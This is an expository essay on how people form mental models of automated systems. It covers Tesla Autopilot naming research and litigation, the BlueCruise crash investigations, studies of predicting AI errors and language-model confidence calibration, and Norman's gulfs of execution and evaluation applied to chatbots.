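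*What's In A Name?* (2018), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that 40% of Americans in its survey expected systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves. This shows that the false belief was common, but not that the names caused it. To test whether they did, researchers need to change the name and see whether the answers change.

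In a 2018 telephone survey for IIHS, 2,005 American drivers said what they thought would be safe to do while a driver assistance system was on (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Each driver answered questions about two system names, chosen at random from five: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). Interviewers did not mention the brands, according to NOLN's *IIHS Report* (2019).

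When the system was called Autopilot, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Drivers were also more likely to think it safe to text or read a book with Autopilot, though only 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap.

Names can also lead people to underestimate a system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for driving with hands off the wheel, yet at least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not think this would be safe.

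Because Teoh assigned the names at random, differences between the drivers who heard each name can't explain the gap. But Autopilot was also the most famous of the five, so some drivers had surely heard of Tesla's system and may have based their answers on news stories and videos instead of the name itself. Most of the drivers had also never used any of these systems, and owners might understand them better.

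### One system, two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave 90 people a short introduction to a Level 2 system under an invented name. Half learned about "AutonoDrive", in training that emphasised the system's capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about the same system in the same vehicle as "DriveAssist", in training that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The training came as a printed quick-start guide, a video or a session with an instructor. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. After the training, participants answered questions about the system and then drove it on a highway in Maryland.

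The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system and was slower to take back control, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). After the groups drove the car, some of the differences in what they believed persisted and others grew.

This seems to contradict Beggiato and Krems, whose groups became more alike. The results probably differ because Beggiato and Krems simulated a motorway with situations the cruise control could not handle, while a single drive on an ordinary highway may go smoothly. An optimistic driver and a cautious one can each take a smooth trip as confirmation of what they already believed.

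The experiment cannot show how much the system's name mattered, because the two groups also received different training. Testing the name alone would require giving both groups the same training. But manufacturers tend to choose names and marketing that give the same impression of a system, so the experiment reasonably approximates what buyers encounter.

### Tesla's names in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive without supervision when Tesla published that sentence, and still could not in December 2025.

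Tesla replied that the department had known about one name since 2014 and the other since 2016, and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). While the case was pending, Tesla changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge sided with the department. According to Electrek (2026), the judge described Tesla's naming as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. In December the department accepted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the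 sales suspension would begin. The department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had avoided the suspension by no longer using the word in its California marketing.

Tesla nevertheless asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court in February 2026 to throw out the California DMV's ruling, which it called "deeply flawed", according to Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla argues, among other things, that the department never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

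In Teoh's survey, about half of the drivers asked about Autopilot did not think it safe to take their hands off the wheel, so the name did not mislead everyone. But it led far more people to think this was safe than any rival name did. The survey did not cover "Full Self-Driving", which is a much more explicit claim, nor did it measure what Tesla's customers believed after reading the website and the warnings in the car.

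In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Tesla buyers in a separate suit could not sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling does not address whether the statement was true or what people took it to mean. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

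### What regular users believe

Owners have had time to learn what their cars can do. In 2022, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, ProPilot Assist and Autopilot. The NTSB cites their finding that 12% to 52% of users, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more non-driving activities behind the wheel.

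Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, and ProPilot Assist users were the least. If names were the main influence, Autopilot users should have ranked highest. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and doing that every day may teach them more than any name can. Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla buyers also differ, so the survey cannot show how much of the gap is due to the systems. A driver who is comfortable treating a car as self-driving may also still know that it isn't.

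Drivers from all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and thought this was safer than doing them when driving by hand. They could be partly right, since looking at a phone may be less dangerous when the car keeps its lane and distance by itself. But drivers can lose that advantage by looking for longer or more often.

In a 2025 study, Mueller and colleagues recorded people driving in everyday traffic with a system that required their hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first warning for having their hands off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. With warnings that frequent, they must have known the rule. Some warnings may have gone to people who were holding the wheel too lightly, because the car detected hands only by the turning force on the wheel. Still, the frequency suggests that many drivers treated the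 warning as a routine prompt to touch the wheel.

### The BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB investigated two nighttime crashes from early 2024 in which a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary car. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact in either crash.

In San Antonio, a man driving home to Houston at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing its driver. The road was lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen for directions to a charging station.

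The camera's data show otherwise. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second, and his last look lasted 0.2 seconds. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it.

The NTSB judged that the driver understood BlueCruise and its limits but relied on it too much. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he showed knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. Earlier in the trip, when BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required, he had responded to the alert within two seconds.

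This is good evidence that he knew he had to supervise the car, but weaker evidence that he knew how it would respond to a stopped Honda. He would not have learned the 65 mph rule from thousands of miles of driving unless he had met a stopped car at that speed, and the manual did not mention the rule. The conversation with Ford also took place two weeks after the crash, when he had good reason to have read up on the system.

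He may also have learned something false from the alerts. The camera system warned drivers after five seconds of continuously looking away, but even a very short glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who glances up every second or two hears no alert and could reasonably conclude that such glances are enough. The NTSB has asked Ford to make the system add up short glances over a longer period.

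In Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing two people. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been going no faster than 64. She may have thought the car was driving itself, or "auto drive" may just have been her name for BlueCruise. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit, and she was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the camera system registered looking at it as looking at the road. With so many causes, the crash is weak evidence about her mental model.

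The NTSB nonetheless states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. For the Philadelphia crash, this goes beyond the evidence, since the NTSB reports that it could not establish how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise.

### Knowing the limits and ignoring them

The San Antonio crash and the hands-off warnings suggest that many drivers look away even though they know the rule, not because they wrongly think the car can drive itself. In an earlier crash at Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone while Tesla's Autopilot was on. The NTSB counts this as deliberate misuse, and better information alone would probably not have prevented it.

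But a driver can know the rule and still misjudge the risk. Suppose a driver comes upon a stopped car in a fast lane once every 50,000 miles on average. The chance of not meeting one in the first 11,000 miles is about 80%. After that much trouble-free driving, most drivers would feel that a two-second look at the screen is safe, and they would nearly always be right. Their experience is accurate but too short to include a stopped car, just as airline pilots can fly for years without meeting a rare mode change.

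Some drivers look at a hazard and still do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues (2018), whom the NTSB cites, had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. This looks like a case of inert knowledge, and distraction cannot explain it.

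False beliefs contribute to unsafe driving, but lessons and manuals can correct only some of them. They can correct a belief about what the system is for, as the DriveAssist training did. They are less effective against a feeling of safety that grows with every uneventful trip, and drivers will probably forget a warning they read once if nothing on the road confirms it.

Design may do more, although the most obvious improvement, steering that works for longer without a break, can backfire. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, which the NTSB also cites, found that drivers engaged in considerably more non-driving activity with a newer system that steered this way than with an older one from the same manufacturer. Some engineers have tried making the steering easier for the driver to override, which also makes the car wander slightly within its lane. Drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect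 and stay more involved, but only if their hands are on the wheel.

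## Predicting when a learned system will be wrong: recommenders, classifiers and language models

Ford's engineers chose 65 mph as the speed above which the cruise control would ignore stationary objects, so Ford could have printed the rule in the manual. Nobody chooses such a limit for a system that learns its behaviour from data. Developers give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. Those numbers determine how the program responds to any new input, but they don't amount to a short list of printable rules. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that developers themselves have to test such a system to make sense of what it has learned.

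Recommenders pick songs or products, classifiers sort cases into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk", and language models write text in reply to a request. People who use these systems need to know when the output will be wrong, but they have little to go on except the outputs they have already seen.

### When the same request gets different answers

Language models are especially hard to predict. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, lists some of the reasons: the models do a wide and changing range of tasks with varying competence, they are sensitive to how a request is worded, and their output is partly random.

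The randomness in a language model's answers comes from sampling. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word). The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%, one user in five will get the wrong answer, and someone who asks twice will get two different answers 32% of the time. An autopilot can look random because the pilot can't see the rules it follows, but even a user who knew all of a language model's probabilities couldn't predict which word would come next. Developers can make the software always take the most likely word, though small rounding differences between runs can still change the output.

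*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, by running each task several times. The consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time.

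Two agents can both succeed in 70% of runs but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds 70% of the time at every task, its consistency is 0.16. A user can learn not to give the first agent the three tasks it fails, but has no similar way to avoid the second agent's failures. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

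Long tasks make a model's errors harder to predict. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied from one attempt to the next. Past experience with an agent is therefore probably least useful for predicting its errors on long tasks.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails at random 5% of the time, and each new user tries it 20 times. About 36% of them (0.95²⁰) would see no failures.

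To be 95% sure that a system's failure rate is under 1%, a user needs to see 299 successes in a row. A system that fails 1% of the time would produce such a run just under 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ < 0.05). If one of the trials fails, the user needs about 470 in total to draw the same conclusion. Hardly anyone checks 300 answers, and checking them requires another way to find the correct answers.

This arithmetic also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the work to come, but failures often cluster in one kind of task. Suppose a program misreads every foreign-currency invoice, and these make up 5% of a company's invoices. An accountant who handles only domestic invoices could see 3,000 correct results in a row, while a colleague in the export office sees only errors. Even a random sample can miss a rare cluster. If the program fails on a kind of invoice that makes up one in 1,000,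 300 random invoices have a 74% chance of including none.

Clustered errors are easier to manage once somebody notices the pattern, because the company can check foreign invoices by hand and leave the rest to the program. If the same errors were spread randomly across all invoices, the company would have to check every invoice or accept the errors.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

People might need fewer trials if someone told them how the system works. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested this with 62 people and an internet radio station that adapted to their tastes. Users could rate songs, complain that a song was too mellow, or tell the station to prefer or avoid music that fitted certain words. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half spent another 15 minutes learning how the program worked, including how it used descriptive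 words to find similar artists and where it got those words. Everyone then used the station as they pleased for five days.

At the beginning and end of the five days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get the station to do something, such as play more music like the Beatles. The group that had learned how the program worked scored higher both times. Neither group's average score changed significantly, so using the station taught people little about it. But among the group without the extra lesson, confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's final 5.3.

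The benefits of the lesson were otherwise modest. It did not make people reliably more satisfied with the music. Those whose understanding improved most were more likely to say that adjusting the station was worth the effort, but this improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. Kulesza and colleagues planned the lesson around each thing a user could do with the station, and the test asked about the same kinds of action, so some of the higher scores may only show that people remembered the lesson.

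Five days is a short time to get to know a system, but most research treats users' understanding as fixed, as Holstein and Satzger (2025) note in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*.

### A partner in a word game

Knowing how a learned system was built may not tell people how it behaves. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) studied WordBot, a program that gave one-word hints to help a player guess a secret word. WordBot could draw on a database recording that Paris is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

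Gero and colleagues therefore worked out what WordBot could do partly by analysing its games. About 35% of its hints for places were bad, compared with 11% for food. It retained no information from earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints in response to a wrong guess.

Eleven people first played while thinking aloud. Some justified hints that were clearly unhelpful. Others immediately blamed the program and were slow to see that they might have misunderstood a hint, such as one that meant the opposite of the secret word.

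Another 89 people played five or ten rounds online and then answered questions about WordBot. Those who won less often were more likely to think that it remembered earlier rounds and adjusted its hints to their guesses. People who played ten rounds understood it no better than those who played five, though five extra rounds is not much practice. These results also don't show that accurate beliefs helped people win. Thinking that each hint responds to the last guess may mislead players, but players who keep losing also see more hints and may read more into them.

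### Errors that people can learn

An error boundary separates the inputs a learned system gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested which error boundaries people can learn. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with an AI assistant called Marvin, which classified each object as defective or not. The workers could not tell for themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

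A worker should accept only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right, because at 80% the gains and losses cancel. To make money, workers had to discover which objects Marvin got wrong. In one version these were small circles. One worker first learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles, then made several costly mistakes on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

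Workers earned less when the boundary had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less regular. The table shows the four versions they compared and the average amount, calculated from the payoffs, that a worker would earn by accepting Marvin's answer.

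| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the pattern | Error rate on other objects | Accepting when the object fits | Accepting when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. In the last, where Marvin could be wrong about any object, they barely improved, and only about half chose correctly. Random errors hide a pattern, but the payoffs may also explain some of this result. Even for a worker who knew the pattern perfectly, accepting an answer outside it carried a 15% chance of losing 16 cents and gained only one cent on average, so pressing "compute" every time was nearly as good.

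The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out people who weren't trying. This may have excluded some who were trying but could not find the pattern, in which case the boundaries are harder to learn than the results suggest.

### Updates that move the errors

What a user has learned about a system's error boundary can stop being true when the developer updates the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a classifier with 95% accuracy to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but it now makes mistakes on elderly patients.

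Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and she catches every one because she reviews those cases herself. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, whose cases she no longer reviews. The classifier is more accurate, but the number of errors that affect patients has risen from zero to 20.

The researchers tested this with Marvin. Workers played 150 rounds, and an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update only removed errors, for example by narrowing the error boundary from blue squares to small blue squares, the workers' results improved. When it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not been updated. Their results later stabilised as they learned the new boundary, so the harm from a single update may be temporary, but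 frequent updates could keep users from ever catching up.

Real classifiers can change a lot in this way. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on crime, credit and hospital deaths. The retrained versions were better overall, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the earlier versions' correct answers. Penalizing new errors during training could raise this share. Some of the increase came with little loss of accuracy, but keeping nearly all the old correct answers could reduce accuracy more.

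### From one answer to the next

Marvin had one task, but a language model has so many that nobody can learn an error boundary for each by trial and error. Instead, people see a few answers and guess how the model will do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how it had answered another question, and asking again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

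For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first didn't change how well people expected it to answer the second. When it did, their new expectation was often sensible but wrong. For instance, Llama-2 correctly gave the position of a football player called Claire after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question about her teammate Alice, but it got that question wrong.

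A more capable model can do worse in practice because users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user may rightly give the first model only arithmetic, but conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it problems it can't solve.

To look for this in real models, the researchers trained a program on the survey to estimate people's beliefs, then compared its estimates with eight models' answers. When wrongly trusting a model was no worse than wrongly doubting it, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When wrong trust was 99 times as bad, their expectations fitted GPT-4 worst.

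The second result is weaker than it sounds. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The score was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model, so people would have given either model roughly a 60% chance of success on questions it was going to fail. People's poor predictions of both models' failures matter more than the small difference between the scores.

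Newer research also finds that success on one question is a poor guide to success on a similar one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that changing single words in simple problems about cause and effect, such as what happens to soup on a stove, raised or lowered the accuracy of 46 models. People's accuracy changed in similar ways. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) argues that a correct answer cannot show how a model reached it, and finds that a model's internal workings, which ordinary users cannot see, help predict whether it can solve the same sum in another format.

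### The model's confidence and the user's

Users would have to guess less if they could tell how sure a model was of each answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. It compared this with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. The experiments had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

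The researchers measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while the confidence of people who read the ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that did not reach the reader.

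People were also more confident in longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong. They averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", though this difference was not reliable.

People were much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and in these cases people judged the answers more accurately. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the topics to find a better answer when the model seemed unsure.

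The experiments deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People might have been less overconfident about a more ordinary set of questions.

### Can newer models report their own confidence?

These models are now old, and newer ones answer many more questions correctly. The confidence figures that models give when asked how sure they are have not improved as steadily.

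*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 questions to 15 models and scored them by the squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Two models beat the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave clearly higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

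Results also depend on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge the age of a writer. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had given it. This was one unusual task, and it does not contradict the better results on *ConfidenceBench*, but users cannot assume that confidence is informative on one task because it was on another.

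Agents have a similar problem predicting whether they will complete a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the models it tested were overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, when a user would most want a warning.

Some language models may contain better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal of accuracy in fairly small models that their stated confidence did not use. Adjusting the models to match their stated confidence to this signal made that confidence considerably more accurate. The study does not establish whether the method works on larger models.

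People who know the subject may be able to predict when a model will be wrong by judging how hard the question is. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments, and human experts rated the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction. The models were more accurate on predictions the experts rated easier and more feasible. The models' own confidence did not indicate which predictions were more likely to be right.

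### Better predictions or only more confidence

Whether explanations help depends partly on what users are trying to predict. The radio lesson, which explained how a system worked in general, helped people choose actions that would change the music. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations in support of particular answers did little to help people judge whether those answers were right. A language model can write a plausible defence of a wrong answer, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't easily spot the fault.

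An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found the same danger when people used a language model to check whether claims were true. People who saw explanations or retrieved text had an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when their judgements were wrong, and confidence was higher with retrieved text than with explanations. People who had no help were appropriately unsure.

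Explanations help more when the task is to predict what the model will say. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) showed people a model's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. People predicted more accurately and more confidently when they also saw the model's explanation. Without it, they tended to assume the model would repeat its first answer. The benefit varied with how the researchers altered the question, so it may not carry over to the changes users make in everyday work.

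This is good evidence that explanations can improve people's mental models, but users can predict a system's answer without knowing whether that answer is right. For example, a user who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may correctly predict that a system will output "Sydney".

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives users much more text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that users often take these steps as evidence of competence and confidence. For language models in general, how decisive a model sounds often does not match its internal confidence, and even careful prompting does not fully fix this. Given how people responded to longer explanations in the earlier experiments, the extra text could easily make users more confident without helping them notice errors.

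Developers can also tell users where a system tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* proposes short descriptions of how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For the invoice program, one sentence about foreign currency would be more useful than an explanation of each result. Developers can write it only if they have found the cluster of errors, and they have to recheck it after every update.

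## From direct manipulation to prompts: the gulfs of execution and evaluation

Someone who knows where a language model tends to fail still has to tell it what they want and then judge its output. Norman illustrated these two difficulties, the gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation, with his refrigerator. The full theory dates from the mid-1980s, when many people still controlled computers by typing commands.

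### From goal to action and back

Norman divided the use of a machine into seven stages:

1. Set a goal.
2. Form an intention to do something about it.
3. Work out which actions to take.
4. Carry them out.
5. Perceive what the system shows.
6. Interpret it.
7. Evaluate the result against the goal.

Stages 2 to 4 take a person across the gulf of execution, and stages 5 to 7 bring them back across the gulf of evaluation. In Norman's example, a man prints a draft letter and thinks it looks wrong. He intends to improve its appearance, but that intention barely specifies what to do. He decides to replace the indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, and works out that he must change every ".pp" in the file to ".sp". After typing the changes, he has to format and print the letter again to find out whether it looks better.

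Norman called the stages an approximation. People skip some and repeat others. An operator watching a plant, for example, may start by perceiving an alarm and then form a goal.

Users can narrow a gulf by learning, and designers can narrow it by changing the machine. Someone running a bath cares about the temperature and the total flow, but separate taps control the hot and cold water. To make the water hotter without changing the flow, the bather has to turn both. A single-lever tap controls temperature and flow directly, though a first-time user may have to learn which way to move it.

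### Meaning and form

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) identified two kinds of distance within each gulf. Semantic distance concerns whether people can say what they want to the machine and whether its display shows what they want to know. Articulatory distance concerns how well the form of a movement, a typed word or a picture fits its meaning.

Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If a gauge shows only the level, the operator has to watch it and work out the rate, so the semantic distance is long. Displaying the rate shortens that distance. A moving graph and a table of numbers can give the same information, but the graph has the shorter articulatory distance because its shape changes as the rate does.

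The distances depend on the task. A piano is more direct than a violin for playing middle C, since the pianist only has to find the key and press it. The violin is more direct for vibrato, a slight wavering of the pitch.

Practice can make a long distance feel short. One expert user of the text editor vi said that he thought "delete that word" and his fingers typed "dw". Hutchins and colleagues point out that he had crossed the gulf through his own effort, and that it would be just as wide for the next user. They attribute the feeling of directness to how little mental effort an interface takes to use, but they offer no way to measure that effort or compare distances.

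### One photograph, three interfaces

A woman photographs a friend standing at a window, and the friend's face comes out too dark. She could fix the photo with a typed command, a brightness slider or a chatbot that edits pictures.

With the command line, she has to know that a command such as "brighten photo.jpg 20" exists and turn "a bit brighter" into a number. She can't see the effect until she opens the new file and compares it with the old one. With the slider, she drags to the right and watches the picture brighten until the face looks good, without needing to know beforehand how bright that is. But both methods brighten the whole picture, so the window may now be a white blur.

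The chatbot lets her type what she means, "make her face a bit brighter but leave the window alone", but "a bit" is an imprecise amount. She must also check the whole picture, because the chatbot may have changed her friend's smile or the pattern on her scarf.

| | Can she say what she means? | Does the form of the input fit? | Does the form of the output fit? | Can she judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
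| Command | Only for the whole picture | No, she types a name and a number | No, until she opens the file | Yes, by comparing two files |
| Slider | Only for the whole picture | Yes, further right is brighter | Yes, the picture changes as she drags | Yes, immediately |
| Chatbot | Yes | Poorly, for an amount | Yes, she gets a picture | The face quickly, the rest only by careful checking |

Compared with the slider, the chatbot narrows the gulf of execution for meaning, widens it for form, and widens the gulf of evaluation.

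### What direct manipulation gains and gives up

The slider is an example of direct manipulation, a term coined by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In his definition, the object of interest stays on the screen, people act on it with physical movements or labelled buttons instead of complex commands, and each small step is quick, reversible and immediately visible.

Direct manipulation seemed to close both gulfs because the user acts on the same picture she uses to judge the result. She doesn't have to translate her wish into a command or a report back into a picture. Hutchins and colleagues contrast this with typing a command that lists files. The list contains only names, and changing a name on the screen does nothing to the file. When people can drag what seems to be the file itself, they feel they are handling it themselves instead of asking an intermediary to.

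But Hutchins and colleagues also saw limits to direct manipulation. If the woman had 200 dark photographs, she would have to drag the slider 200 times, but could brighten them all with one short script. A picture of one file is a poor way to refer to "every file from last March", whereas language can describe a whole class of things, including things that are not on the screen. Dragging also makes precision depend on a steady hand. An interface that closely fits one kind of task may be useless for others, and one that matches how people already think about a task may keep them from discovering a better way to think about it.

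Direct manipulation does not help people who don't understand the task, either. Someone who cannot tell why a photograph looks dull will not learn why by moving a slider. Hutchins and colleagues attributed this difficulty to the task rather than the interface.

In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts wrote that direct manipulation encourages people to see a computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to see it as an assistant or coworker.

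### Talking to a phone

Voice assistants let researchers see what happened when people used such a language interface in daily life. For a small early study, *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people, mostly British and mostly men, who said they regularly used Siri, Google Now or Cortana.

The gulf of execution remained. People began with ordinary sentences, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, then dropped words and spoke more slowly until the assistant did what they wanted. They were learning its language, much as the vi user had learned to type "dw". Unlike a menu, the assistant did not list its options, and half of them said they did not know what theirs could do.

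Luger and Sellen found a deep gulf of evaluation as well. All the participants wanted to look at the screen to confirm anything complex, and many would not let the assistant make phone calls in case it rang the wrong person. This defeated the purpose of the assistant, which people mainly wanted for times when their hands were busy, such as while cycling or looking after children. Most also could not tell whether the assistant was learning from them.

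Siri's jokes drew people in but misled some of them about its abilities. Users with less technical knowledge expected more at first and tended to blame themselves when it failed. Users who understood the difficulty of speech recognition expected less and tried other wordings. The Google Now users spoke of it as a tool and had more accurate expectations, but there were only five of them.

The interviews relied on what people remembered and chose to mention. The most common complaint was that the assistant misheard words, which people avoid by typing to a chatbot. But typing doesn't help them find out what the system can do or whether it did what they asked.

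### Gulfs proposed for generative AI

People can ask a language model for almost anything, in almost any words. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that this narrows the gulf of execution but creates a "gulf of envisioning" between a person's first vague intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model could do with it. They divide this new gulf into three gaps.

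In the main example, a woman needs a toast for her friend Taylor's retirement party and types "Write a toast for Taylor". The capability gap is her difficulty working out what the model could do and how to break the job into steps it can follow. She could ask for a five-minute speech with a humorous twist and a mention of golf, but she has to think of these things first. The instruction gap is her difficulty putting her request into words, since replacing "heartfelt" with "punchy" may change the speech in ways she does not foresee.

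The intentionality gap appears when she reads the result. If she had written the toast herself, she would have decided along the way what it should be about. Because she skipped that work, she has no clear standard for judging the draft and can't easily tell whether the model could do better. She may also become attached to the first version and only polish it, as people often do with early ideas in design.

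Subramonyam and colleagues support this with earlier research on writing, problem-solving and art, and with an analysis of existing AI tools. They did not run an experiment, so their paper can't show how common or serious each gap is.

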